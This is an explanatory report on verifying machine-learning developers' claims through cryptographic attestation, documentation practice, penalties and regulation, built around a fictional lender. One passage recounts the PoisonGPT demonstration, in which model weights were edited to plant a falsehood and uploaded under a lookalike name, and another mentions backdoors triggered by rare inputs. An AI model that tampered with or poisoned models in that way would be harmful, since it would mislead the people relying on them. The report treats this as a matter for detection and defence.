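# Verifying Developers' Claims About Machine Learning: Attestation to Regulators and Third-Party Verifiers

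## What is attestation, and who proves what to whom?

An attestation is a signed statement that something is true, made for people who cannot check it themselves. In machine learning, it usually concerns the data and procedure used to train a model, or how well the model performs. The practice draws on auditing, where companies pay outsiders to vouch for their statements, and on computer security, where engineers have worked for more than two decades on ways for one computer to check another. New laws are one reason for the interest in attestation. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2024) cites the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, and a draft American Algorithmic Accountability Act. Both would hold developers accountable for the statistical make-up of their training data, but neither specifies a technical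 way to check it.

A fictional lender uses a model to decide loan applications. It tells its regulator that 48% of the records in its training dataset are women's, that it trained the model on that dataset alone by a stated recipe, that the model is 81% accurate, and that this is the model now deciding loans. The accuracy figure has a real counterpart in *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024). The paper reports 81.09% accuracy for a small neural network trained on records from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

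The lender's statements follow the ML pipeline, the steps from collecting data to deploying the model. The training data are records of past loans and their outcomes. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an application into a decision, to reduce its errors on those records. The census model has about 308,000 weights, while large language models have billions. The recipe fixes the model's architecture (how many layers, of what size) and settings such as the number of passes over the data. The lender then tests the model on records it has held back, and deploys it. Each statement about these steps is a claim, meaning that it could be true or false. The lender is called the prover because it has to support the claims, and the regulator is called the verifier because it decides whether to accept them.

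Duddu and colleagues reject simply having the lender hand over its records, for two reasons. First, the records are sensitive and commercially valuable, so disclosure may be illegal or unacceptable to the lender. Second, disclosure alone is open to manipulation. A dishonest lender could train the model on one file and hand over another in which 48% of the records are women's. Counting the women in that file would not show whether the model was trained on it.

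### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A developer can tie a claim to a particular file by using a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one record gives a different hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A regulator that holds h(D), the hash of the training file D, can therefore check later whether a file it is given is D or a substitute.

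A digital signature identifies who made a statement. The signer keeps a secret key sk and publishes a matching public key pk. To sign a message m, the signer computes a signature σ = Sign(sk, m). Anyone can then run Verify(pk, m, σ), which returns true or false. If it returns true, the holder of sk signed m and nobody has altered m since. This does not mean that m is true, because the lender could sign the 48% figure even if it were false.

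A commitment lets the lender fix a file's contents now and reveal them later, or never. The lender picks a long random number r, joins it to the file D and publishes the hash c = h(r‖D). If the regulator later demands to see the file, the lender produces r and D, and the regulator recomputes the hash and checks that it matches c. Without r, anyone who suspected that the lender had bought a certain commercial dataset could hash that dataset and compare the result with c.

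In the Laminator system, Duddu and colleagues combine hashes and signatures into short records. The signing key belongs to a mechanism that the prover should be unable to tamper with, and the mechanism signs a result only after computing it. For the lender the records would look like this:

| Claim | What the signed record binds together |
|---|---|
| 48% of the training records are women's | the figure; the hash of the training data |
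| The model comes from those data and that recipe | the hashes of the model, the training data and the recipe |
| The model is 81% accurate | the figure; the hashes of the model and the test data |
| This model decided this application | the hashes of the model, the application and the decision |

The hash of the training data appears in both the record of the women's share and the record of training. A regulator with both records can conclude, without seeing the file, that the lender trained the model on a file in which 48% of the records were women's. Duddu and colleagues call this chaining, and most records are of little use without it. For example, proof that a particular model made a decision is useful only if the regulator also knows how good that model is. Somebody the regulator trusts must also certify that the test data are suitable, because a score of 81% on easy cases would mean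 very little.

### Three meanings of one word

People in different professions use "attestation" for different things, and a regulator who asks for one may receive another.

Self-attestation is a company's own signed statement. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the international standards bodies use for testing and certification, defines attestation as issuing a statement that something has been shown to meet specified requirements. It calls the statement a declaration if the company responsible for the product issues it, and a certification if an independent body does. A consultant whom the company hires and controls still counts as the company, so a lender cannot turn its declaration into a certification by paying such a consultant to write it. The vocabulary also distinguishes verification, which confirms a claim about past events or results, from validation,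 which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. The lender's statements about data, training and accuracy can be verified. Its statement about the model now deciding loans fits the definition of verification less well, because it has to remain true after it is made.

An auditor's attestation is a professional conclusion about somebody else's claim. *Attest Engagements*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the United States, covers accountants who report on a matter for which another party is responsible. The accountant must be independent in attitude and have suitable criteria to measure against. The criteria must be free from bias, measurable, relevant, and complete enough to include anything that would change the conclusion. A lender's claim of "81% accurate" is incomplete until the lender says which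 test data the figure comes from, and perhaps which groups of borrowers it covers.

The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026) describes three current American types of engagement, which differ in strength: an examination; a review, which gives less assurance; and an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the accountant reports what specified checks found. In February 2026 the profession's standard-setters proposed a revision that would apply to engagements beginning in mid-2029 or later. Its new subject-specific sections cover sustainability reporting, not AI. Accountants want the AI work, but *A new frontier*, in the same journal, reported in November 2025 that they had not agreed on what to call it ("AI audit", "assurance over AI" and "evaluation report" were all in use), had no comprehensive set of criteria, and rarely got access to developers' proprietary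 software.

Technical attestation is a signed record of which computation was run on which inputs, produced by a mechanism meant to prevent the prover from forging it. It involves no opinion. A machine can establish that 48% of the records in a file carry the label "female", but not whether 48% is the right share or whether the labels are correct. An accountant might struggle to do the same count for a file of a billion rows. The two kinds of attestation are therefore complementary, because an auditor can use technical records as evidence and supply the judgement they lack.

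### From exact software to properties

Technical attestation began with a narrower question than any of the lender's: is this exact software running on that distant computer? Engineers call the answer remote attestation. Poritz, Schunter and colleagues (2004), in *Property Attestation*, describe how it worked on a computer with a Trusted Platform Module, a small tamper-resistant chip. The chip holds a register R, which starts at zero. Before the computer runs a piece of software x, the software already running hashes x and has the chip update the register:

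R ← h(R ‖ h(x))

The start-up code does this for the boot loader, the boot loader for the operating system, and so on. Each new value depends on everything before it, so the final value reflects the whole sequence. The verifier sends a fresh random challenge so that the computer can't replay an old answer. The chip signs the register's contents together with the challenge and returns them. The verifier then compares the result with the values it expects from software it considers safe. Malicious software can still run, but the chip ensures that it leaves a trace.

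Poritz and colleagues, who worked at IBM, thought the approach worked well for a company checking its own nearly identical machines but poorly almost everywhere else. A verifier has to know the hash of every acceptable combination of software. It also learns everything that runs on the other machine, most of which it doesn't need to know. And it favours particular products, because it recognises a vendor's file rather than the security that the file provides. Sadeghi and Stüble made much the same case in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* in 2004, but put more emphasis on competition, since a content provider could refuse to deal with any computer that ran Linux.

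As a remedy, both papers proposed attesting a property of the software while keeping its identity private. In Sadeghi and Stüble's scheme, a trusted third party examines a configuration S, decides that it has a property P, such as strict separation between programs, and signs a certificate linking S to P. The computer then has to convince the verifier that its chip has signed some configuration, that the third party has signed a certificate for P, and that both signatures concern the same configuration. It can do this without revealing S by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Chen, Landfermann and colleagues later published a protocol for this idea in *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (2006).

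The weak point was the third party's judgement. Sadeghi and Stüble conceded that working out which properties a configuration has is difficult, if not impossible, in practice, and their paper does not cover how to do it. Machine learning is in some ways an easier case. A short program can compute the share of women in a dataset, whereas experts have to judge whether an operating system "protects privacy". The third party then only has to vouch for the program, the hardware and where the data came from.

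Duddu and colleagues brought the idea to machine learning in 2023 and coined the term ML property attestation for technical mechanisms that let a prover show a verifier that a model has some relevant property. The property may concern the training data, the training process, the model, or a single output. Their own experiments examined the make-up of training data and relied largely on statistical clues in the finished model. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, extended property attestation to large language models and gave it a general form. An operation takes inputs and produces outputs. A property is a statement about how the operation, inputs and outputs are related, and the evidence is a signed record of all three. "Training on D by recipe T produced M" and "testing M on this file gave 81%" both fit this form.

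### What each party knows, wants and might do

The lender knows its data, training recipe and model, and wants the regulator to accept its claims while spending and revealing as little as possible. Laminator lists what a dishonest prover might do: train with a different recipe or different data than it states, misreport accuracy or fairness, or return an output that the model did not produce. It also assumes that the prover controls everything on its own computers, including the operating system, except for one protected area of the processor. This assumption is strong but fair, because the lender owns the machines and a check that relied on its administrators' good behaviour would amount to self-attestation.

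The regulator wants to avoid accepting a false claim. It knows the required value (say, at least 45% women) and something about the population from which the lender drew its records. Duddu and colleagues also give it the model's weights, because they assume that a prover who wants to pass will cooperate. That may be reasonable when the verifier is a customer buying the model, but a lender might guard its weights as closely as its data, and Chantasantitam and colleagues designed their system so that both can stay secret.

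Verifiers can misbehave too. Duddu and colleagues assume a "semi-honest" verifier, meaning one that follows the procedure correctly but tries to learn more about the training data than it is entitled to. They argue that a prospective buyer has no reason to sabotage the check but may well be curious. The assumption also allows faster cryptographic protocols than those needed to withstand a party who breaks the rules. It fits less well when the verifier is a competitor's auditor or gains from a rejection. Even if the procedure reveals only truthful answers, a verifier who may ask for the share of women, then of women under 30, then of women under 30 in one city, can learn a good deal about the dataset.

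A trusted authority is a party whose statements the verifier accepts without further proof. In Laminator, the trusted authorities are the chip maker, which certifies the keys used to sign the records, and organisations that certify datasets or models. An authority that certified a worthless test set, or let a signing key leak, could undermine every claim that depended on it. Sadeghi and Stüble therefore wanted participants to be able to detect misconduct by the third party as well as trust it.

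Chantasantitam and colleagues add an initiator, the party that requests the evidence. In classic remote attestation, the verifier sends the challenge itself and waits for the reply. That does not suit a model that a lender trains once but that a regulator, and every bank considering buying the loans, may want to examine two years later. The initiator tells the prover which operation to run and on which inputs, collects the signed record, and passes it to any verifier who asks. The initiator could be the lender's compliance office, an outside laboratory, or an applicant who wants proof of which model rejected her. It has no signing key and cannot forge a record, but it can choose which records to pass on. For example, a compliance office that requested ten test runs might forward only the best.

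The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, divides the work differently. Its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) separates the verifier, which evaluates the evidence, from the relying party, which acts on the result. The word "attester" is easy to misread because computer scientists use it for the machine being examined, while the PCAOB standard uses it for the accountant who does the examining.

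| Role | Sadeghi and Stüble | Birkholz and colleagues | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | attestor | attester | responsible party |
| Weighs the evidence | challenger | verifier | practitioner (the accountant) |
| Acts on the result | challenger | relying party | user of the report |
| Vouches for tools or reference values | trusted third party | endorser, reference value provider | no direct equivalent |

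Separating the two jobs affects who sees the evidence. In what Birkholz and colleagues call a "passport" arrangement, the lender would give its evidence to a specialist verifier and show the result to the regulator and anyone else. In their "background-check" arrangement, the lender would give the evidence to the regulator, which would forward it to the specialist. Evidence may contain sensitive details, which the background check can expose to the regulator as well as the specialist.

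### When the prover is several firms

So far the lender has done everything itself, but few lenders would. Suppose a data broker sells it the loan records, a model developer trains a general model, a consultancy fine-tunes that model (trains it further) on the records, and a cloud company owns the computers. The lender only deploys the result. It still makes all the claims to the regulator, but it knows first-hand only that this is the model in use. For the other claims, it is repeating what its suppliers told it.

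Each link now has its own prover and verifier. The broker has to satisfy the consultancy about the records, and the consultancy has to satisfy the lender about the fine-tuning, before the lender can satisfy the regulator. Birkholz and colleagues allow one firm to hold several roles and several firms to share one. There are also more secrets to protect. The broker may not want the lender to see the raw records, and the developer may not want the consultancy to see the weights of its general model. The claim "trained on those records alone" is also no longer literally true, because the developer had already trained the general model on other data.

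Chained records can cross these boundaries. The record that Chantasantitam and colleagues define for fine-tuning contains the hashes of the starting model, the added data, the settings and the resulting model. If the developer has a record of how it produced the starting model, both records contain that model's hash, so the regulator can trace the model back from firm to firm. If a supplier has no record, the chain stops there and the regulator has to rely on that supplier's word. The cloud company is a separate case because it controls the machines that the others depend on. The same design treats whoever controls the host computer as the adversary, so the records are meant to remain reliable even if the cloud company tampers with storage or network traffic.

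### The requirements for a method

Researchers judge attestation methods by requirements that follow from these interests. Duddu and colleagues begin with confidentiality, which requires that the verifier learn nothing about the training data except whether the claim holds. A method must also be effective, meaning that it rarely accepts false claims or rejects true ones. They used a limit of 5% for each kind of error. At that limit, one in twenty lenders with false claims would pass, which may be tolerable in a first screening but hardly in a final ruling.

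Besides effectiveness with honest provers, they require robustness, meaning that the false acceptance rate must stay low even when the prover is trying to cheat. Robustness doesn't cover false rejections, because a cheating prover gains nothing from being rejected. It is probably the first requirement for regulators to check. A regulator with the legal power to inspect the data can give up some confidentiality, but a method that fails against dishonest lenders fails in the cases where it is needed.

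A method should also be efficient, but papers define efficiency differently. Duddu and colleagues define it as an acceptable amount of computation and communication overall. Laminator counts only the overhead that attestation adds to work already running on protected hardware, as do Chantasantitam and colleagues. That measure is fair for a lender that already has such hardware, but it understates the overhead for a lender that would have to switch to it.

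The Laminator paper adds two requirements for using attestation in practice, scalability and versatility. A scalable method serves many provers and verifiers. Having two parties compute jointly on hidden data can protect confidentiality, but both must be online together and repeat the training for each verification, which is impractical for a lender with a regulator, three auditors and forty client banks. A versatile method can handle many properties and be extended to new ones with little effort. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others to download, offers a more limited service, in which a developer sends in its model and the company computes certain metrics and signs the result. This works for accuracy on a public test, but it does not help the lender prove the share of women in data it may not disclose, how it trained the model, or that a given refusal came from the model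 it submitted.

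## Why is a developer's own documentation not enough?

The cheapest way for the lender to satisfy its regulator is to write its claims down and publish them. Machine learning has had standard forms for this since 2018, when Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet describing how it behaves under given conditions. A datasheet for a dataset records its purpose and contents, how its creators collected and cleaned the data, and which uses it suits. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues presented model cards. A model card describes one model in a page or two, covering its intended uses, training and test data, known weaknesses, and accuracy, broken down by group where possible. The lender's card might show that its model is 81% accurate overall but much less accurate for applicants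 over 60.

These forms are meant to help developers explain their work to others, and neither includes a way to check the answers. Aguirre and Millet point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (2024) that a developer could give a false or partial description of its training set and nobody would be able to tell. They add that publishing the data and code doesn't settle whether the description is true, because two training runs on the same data can produce different weights. Millet works for Mithril Security, which sells technical remedies for this problem, so he has an interest in stressing it, but the argument doesn't depend on his product.

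A developer's documentation can omit information, contain honest mistakes, or include lies. These problems need different remedies. A law can require developers to supply missing information, but that requirement won't correct mistakes they haven't noticed or stop a developer who is willing to lie from supplying false information.

### Missing information

Omissions are the easiest failure in documentation to count. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face and found that most heavily downloaded models had a model card, but that the cards varied a lot in how informative they were. In a sample of 378 cards, *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that more than half had sections on the model's details, training data and intended use, but few had anything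 on ethical considerations or caveats. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that over 90% described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while over 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs. Some of these gaps may be innocent, since a developer who has never studied how its model reaches decisions can't document it.

Large companies' documentation is not reliably better. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, but the fall is hard to interpret because the team had rewritten the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Some developers did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for instance,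 disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on. A model that has already seen the questions can score well from memory, so without this information the published scores are weaker evidence of what the model can do.

Developers that release their model weights often withhold the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examines a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models. Only one report disclosed all three of the data mixture, the amount of text and the computing power.

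Legal duties had made little difference by early 2026. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template in July 2025. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries in January 2026 and found four, none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Enforcement was not due to begin until August 2026, and older models had until August 2027, so the missing summaries were not necessarily breaches. The team scored the four summaries, and a similar document from Microsoft for its Phi-4 model, on up to 242 points. The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus did best, with 92.9% for transparency, and Microsoft's document got 33.3%. Microsoft had answered a question about its use of public data by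 saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

These studies mostly measure whether an answer is present and clear, and a clear answer may still be false. Bria AI said that it had trained its model only on licensed data. The template asks for relatively little detail about licensed data, and Bria's summary scored 87% for transparency and 95% for usefulness. If the statement were false, the summary would read the same and probably score just as high.

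### Honest mistakes

Somebody has to repeat a developer's measurement to find mistakes in it, and this seldom happens. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard test), only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

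Scores can legitimately differ with the wording of the prompt, the permitted length of the answer, or the temperature, which controls how random the output is, so half of all published scores aren't necessarily wrong. But 96.5% of the results lacked at least one of the settings a reader would need to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none. A regulator who gets 76% where the lender reported 81% therefore can't tell whether the lender used different settings, made a mistake or made the number up.

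Some errors arise because a developer compares figures that are not comparable. *Made in Hungary* (2026) examines the results published for several Hungarian language models. Racka's developers tested it on the public validation portion of the HuLU benchmark, although the official ranking uses a hidden test set. They mentioned this only in a table caption. ChatPULI's developers included 7,344 HuLU prompts in its training data and credited part of its improvement to them. Neither team concealed what it had done, but a customer who saw only the headline scores would be misled.

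Developers may also be sincerely wrong about why their models work. Türkoğlu found 73 claims of a new architecture or training method across 28 reports. Only 19 came with a controlled comparison, in which the developer trained the model with and without the change and kept everything else equal, and 34 came with no comparison at all. An untested claim may be true, but when earlier researchers tried many proposed changes in one shared implementation, most did not help there. Türkoğlu used language models from two companies to code the reports and a third model to settle their disagreements, so the exact counts are less certain than the general pattern.

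### Choosing which result to publish

A developer can also mislead people with accurate figures. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It scores each model from these votes, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied two million of these contests, involving 243 models, and found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

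Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each measured score is the true score plus a random error with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of two scores exceeds the true score by 0.56σ, the best of ten by 1.54σ and the best of 27 by about 2σ. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of roughly 20 points either way. If those are 95% margins, σ is about 10 points, so a company that entered 27 identical copies and picked the best score could expect to gain about 20 points. Four other models ranked between the two identical entries, so even a 17-point difference can change a model's rank.

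Arena replied that the margins of the two entries overlap, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could use it. It put the gain from selection at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues had found much larger gains in a simulation, but Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores themselves. This objection seems right. The paper also reports the result inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Many of its authors work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise.

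Both sides therefore accept that there is a gain but disagree about its size. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. The programmer Simon Willison thought that Arena's first public response had missed the main point, which is that developers have an incentive to enter dozens of versions and not disclose the ones that did worse. Developers have the same incentive on any test they can repeat in private. If the lender tried 27 models and reported the best score, its "81%" would be accurate for that test run but would probably overestimate how well the model will do on new applicants. To correct for this, the regulator would need to know how many models the lender had tried, which model cards do not usually include.

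### Lies

The best-known demonstration of a lie about a model's origin is PoisonGPT, which Mithril Security staged in July 2023. The company edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. Its other answers stayed almost unchanged, and its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, differed from the original model's by only 0.1%. Mithril then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h" in the real name.

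PoisonGPT was partly an advertisement for a product Mithril was developing to prove where models come from. Still, it showed that someone can pass off an altered model as a known one and that an ordinary benchmark may not reveal the alteration. It doesn't show how often this happens. Undetected lies don't appear in any statistics, and the studies of model cards were not designed to find them.

Food labels are a rough comparison, and they are easier to check than claims about training data because anyone can buy the product and send it to a laboratory. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their content of vitamins A and C. Some of these errors were surely honest mistakes, but they occurred under a long-standing labelling regime and involved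 simple chemical quantities that an inspector could measure. This error rate gives little reason to assume that unchecked claims about training data are more accurate.

### What a platform's signature covers

An obvious improvement is for someone other than the developer to measure the model. When Hugging Face recomputes a metric and signs the result, a reader no longer has to trust the developer's calculation. But Hugging Face can vouch only for the weights file and the test it used.

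The platform did not monitor the training, so it can't rule out that the test questions were among the training data, or determine how many other models the lender tried and discarded on its own computers. PoisonGPT could have received a genuine signature for its ToxiGen score. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) makes the same point about integrity checks in general. Such a check can establish that a file is the one its publisher signed, but it can't rule out a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a rare input sets off.

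### Can penalties keep developers honest?

Self-reporting has real advantages. It takes little work, because a developer already knows most of the answers and one document can serve every reader. It can also cover things no machine can record, such as what the lender intends the model for or how it obtained borrowers' consent. Honest developers also correct their errors when somebody points them out. Blankvoort and colleagues contacted the four developers whose summaries they had assessed. Only Apertus had replied, and it confirmed the problems and promised to address them in its next summary.

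If a dishonest developer publishes a lie, regulators can fine it, employees and data suppliers can expose it, and competitors can sue it. If these threats are strong enough to deter lying, nobody needs to check every claim. But lawsuits are an uncertain threat. In 2014 the US Supreme Court allowed the juice maker POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over allegedly misleading claims about pomegranate juice, but in 2016 a jury found for Coca-Cola.

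Whether a fine deters lying depends on its size, the chance of detection and the gain from the lie. Suppose that the true share of women in the lender's data is 30%, and that reporting 48% is worth 10 million to it because the true figure would keep its model off the market for a year. If the fine is 15 million and the chance of detection is p, the average penalty for lying is 15p million. A lender that cares only about money will lie unless 15p is more than 10, so p has to exceed two thirds to deter it. If the authorities also confiscate the gain, the lie is worth 10(1 − p) − 15p million on average, and any chance of detection above 40% will deter the lender.

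Shen and colleagues compare penalties in the EU and California. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover for breaches of its transparency provisions. California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, sets no penalty of its own, but Shen and colleagues expect the state to enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The table is based on one euro equalling one dollar and the developer keeping its gain.

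| Maximum penalty | Chance of detection needed to deter a lie worth 10 million |
|---|---|
| €15 million | 67% |
| 3% of a turnover of €1 billion (€30 million) | 33% |
| 3% of a turnover of €10 billion (€300 million) | 3.3% |
| $2,500, for one violation | impossible, even at 100% |
| $2,500 each, for 40,000 violations ($100 million) | 10% |

The European fines may still be too small to deter large companies, because they are maximums and a large company may gain far more than 10 million from a lie. Shen and colleagues point out that an honest disclosure can lead to a lawsuit, for example from the owners of copyrighted material in the training data. Anthropic settled one copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. A developer expecting to pay that much could save roughly a hundred times the €15 million fine by not disclosing its sources. In California, private lawsuits add little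 deterrence, because people who sue under the Unfair Competition Law must show that the failure to disclose cost them money, and they can't collect civil penalties.

The chance of detection is probably also low. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims, and it stopped verifying claims by random sampling. Government agencies have few AI experts, and most statements about training data are very hard to check from the finished model. Unlike Coca-Cola's rivals, who can have its juice analysed, the lender's rivals can't buy its training data and count the women in it.

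Insiders can also expose a developer's lie, and the more of them know about it, the more likely this is. If n people know and each independently has a probability q of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 20 people and a 5% probability each, the chance is about two thirds. With three people, each would need a probability of about 31% to reach the same chance. In practice, colleagues influence each other and share the same fear of losing their jobs, so the real chances are likely to be lower. Whistleblowers are therefore much more useful against large frauds that require many people, such as collecting millions of records without consent, than against one engineer who changes a figure or swaps a file.

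Verification can supply the missing probability of punishment. Suppose a regulator checks a share a of all claims, using a method with a false acceptance rate of f, and fines every lie the method catches. The chance of punishment is then a(1 − f). At the 5% false acceptance rate that Duddu and colleagues took as their limit, the regulator would have to check about 70% of claims for a fine of 15 million to deter a lie worth 10 million. If it checked only 10%, the fine would have to exceed about 105 million. If dishonest developers also learned to fool the method 80% of the time, the fine would have to exceed 500 million at that same 10% checking rate.

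If a regulator raises the fine instead of checking more claims, the honest developers who fail the check will face a larger fine. With a false rejection rate of 5% and checks on 10% of claims, one honest developer in 200 would face a fine of 105 million for a true statement. A regulator could reasonably use a check with this error rate to decide whom to investigate, but it would need stronger evidence before imposing the fine.

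The claim also has to be specific enough that it could be false. Shen and colleagues expect some developers to comply with disclosure rules by using phrases such as "publicly available online content", which could describe almost any dataset. Developers could also over-report. After US law required food labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, since a producer runs little risk by declaring too much. A developer could likewise state that its data "may include" personal information, which would be true whatever the data contained. A lender's claim that "48% of the records in this file are women's" is easier to enforce, provided that the regulator can establish which file the lender meant. Tan and colleagues observe that developers rarely bind their claims cryptographically to the files they describe. Without that link, a lender whose figure turned out to be wrong could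 reply that the regulator had counted the wrong file.

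## Which claims about data, training and models need checking?

Developers make claims about four things: the data, the training process, the finished model and individual outputs. In PAL*M, Chantasantitam and colleagues define signed records for eight operations: three on data, two on training, one on the finished model and two on its outputs. Laws call for claims about all four, but they apply to different developers and take effect on different dates.

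If the lender operates in the EU, it will have duties under the AI Act, which treats credit assessment as a high-risk use. These duties cover data (Article 10), technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV), logs (Article 12), and accuracy and robustness (Article 15). They were to apply from 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. The recitals of the amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attribute the delay to late technical standards and to national assessment frameworks that were not ready.

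The developer of the general-purpose model on which the lender's model is built has different duties. Article 53 requires such developers to keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish the summary of training content that few had produced by January 2026. The article has applied since August 2025. According to an independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

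California has two relevant laws, both in effect since 1 January 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. SB 53 requires frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to publish safety information. New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, became law in December 2025 but was not due to take effect until 1 January 2027. None of the three would apply to the lender's own model, which generates no text or images and needs only a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations to train.

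### Data

Article 10 requires training data to be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It gives no number, and the standards that might have supplied one are late, so for now the lender itself has to turn the requirement into a precise statement, such as "The share of records in file D with the sex field set to female is 0.48." In PAL*M's notation, this is A = Dist(D), where Dist is the program that counts the records and A is the result.

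A group's share of the records doesn't show how its outcomes compare with those of other groups. Duddu and colleagues therefore distinguish the distribution of one attribute from that of several attributes, and both from joint properties, such as the share of each group among the records with a given outcome. Suppose the lender's file has 100,000 records, 48,000 of them women's, and 20,000 of the loans ended in default. If women account for 11,200 of the defaults, their default rate is 23%, against 17% for men. If they account for 9,600, both rates are 20%. The claim "48% women" is true of both files, but a model trained on the first would learn to treat women as worse risks. A lender could deliberately create such a skew by replacing records of women who repaid with records of women who defaulted.

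Claims about origin and licence concern where the records came from and whether the developer had permission to use them. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they bought or licensed them, and whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information. Annex IV will require the lender to describe the provenance of its data and how it selected them. A precise claim would be that every record in D appears in a list signed by supplier S, under a licence that permits training. The data lineage record that Tan and colleagues propose would help verify the first half of this claim. It gives the identifiers, versions and hashes of the datasets and the rules for sampling from them, but does not cover permission to use them.

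Developers rarely train on a file exactly as it arrived. They remove damaged records, reformat the rest and, for a language model, cut the text into tokens, the short pieces that the model processes. The training file then has a different hash from the one the supplier signed. PAL*M links the two files by recording that D′ = PreProc(D), where D is the supplied file and D′ is the training file, along with both hashes. Training programs also read very large datasets from disk in random order, which requires a hash that is the same in any order. An operation called measurement binding produces a record showing that this hash and the ordinary one belong to the same dataset.

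The last kind of data claim is that the developer excluded certain material, such as pirated books or the work of artists who had refused permission. The copyright policy that Article 53 requires has to cover such refusals. Claims of exclusion are similar in form to the other data claims but much harder to support.

### The training process

A claim about the recipe has the form M = Train(D, A, T), where A now stands for the architecture and T for the training settings. For language models, PAL*M adds the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because the same weights are useless or behave differently with a different tokenizer. Annex IV will require the lender to document how it developed its system, including any use of models trained by others, its main design choices and the computing resources used.

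Tan and colleagues break the training process down further, into six claims. These cover data lineage; the code version; a snapshot of the software environment; the settings, including random seeds; the chip type and drivers; and the run's start and end times, with hashes of its log and the resulting model. This detail matters most if somebody later wants to repeat the run, and may seem excessive to a regulator who only wants to know whether the lender used its stated recipe. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments, so it doesn't show how often developers could supply all six.

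A claim about starting weights has the form M′ = Opt(M), where M is an existing model and Opt is an operation from a fixed list. The list includes fine-tuning, quantization (storing each weight with fewer digits, so that the model takes less computing power to run) and pruning (deleting weights that have little effect on the output). Each produces a model with a new hash. If the lender tests its model, quantizes it and deploys the smaller version, the test record is for a model the lender no longer uses.

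Developers may also claim that they trained with a particular method for protecting privacy or fairness. The usual privacy claim is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect the outcome. A training procedure Train has this property, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

P[Train(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[Train(D′) ∈ S] + δ

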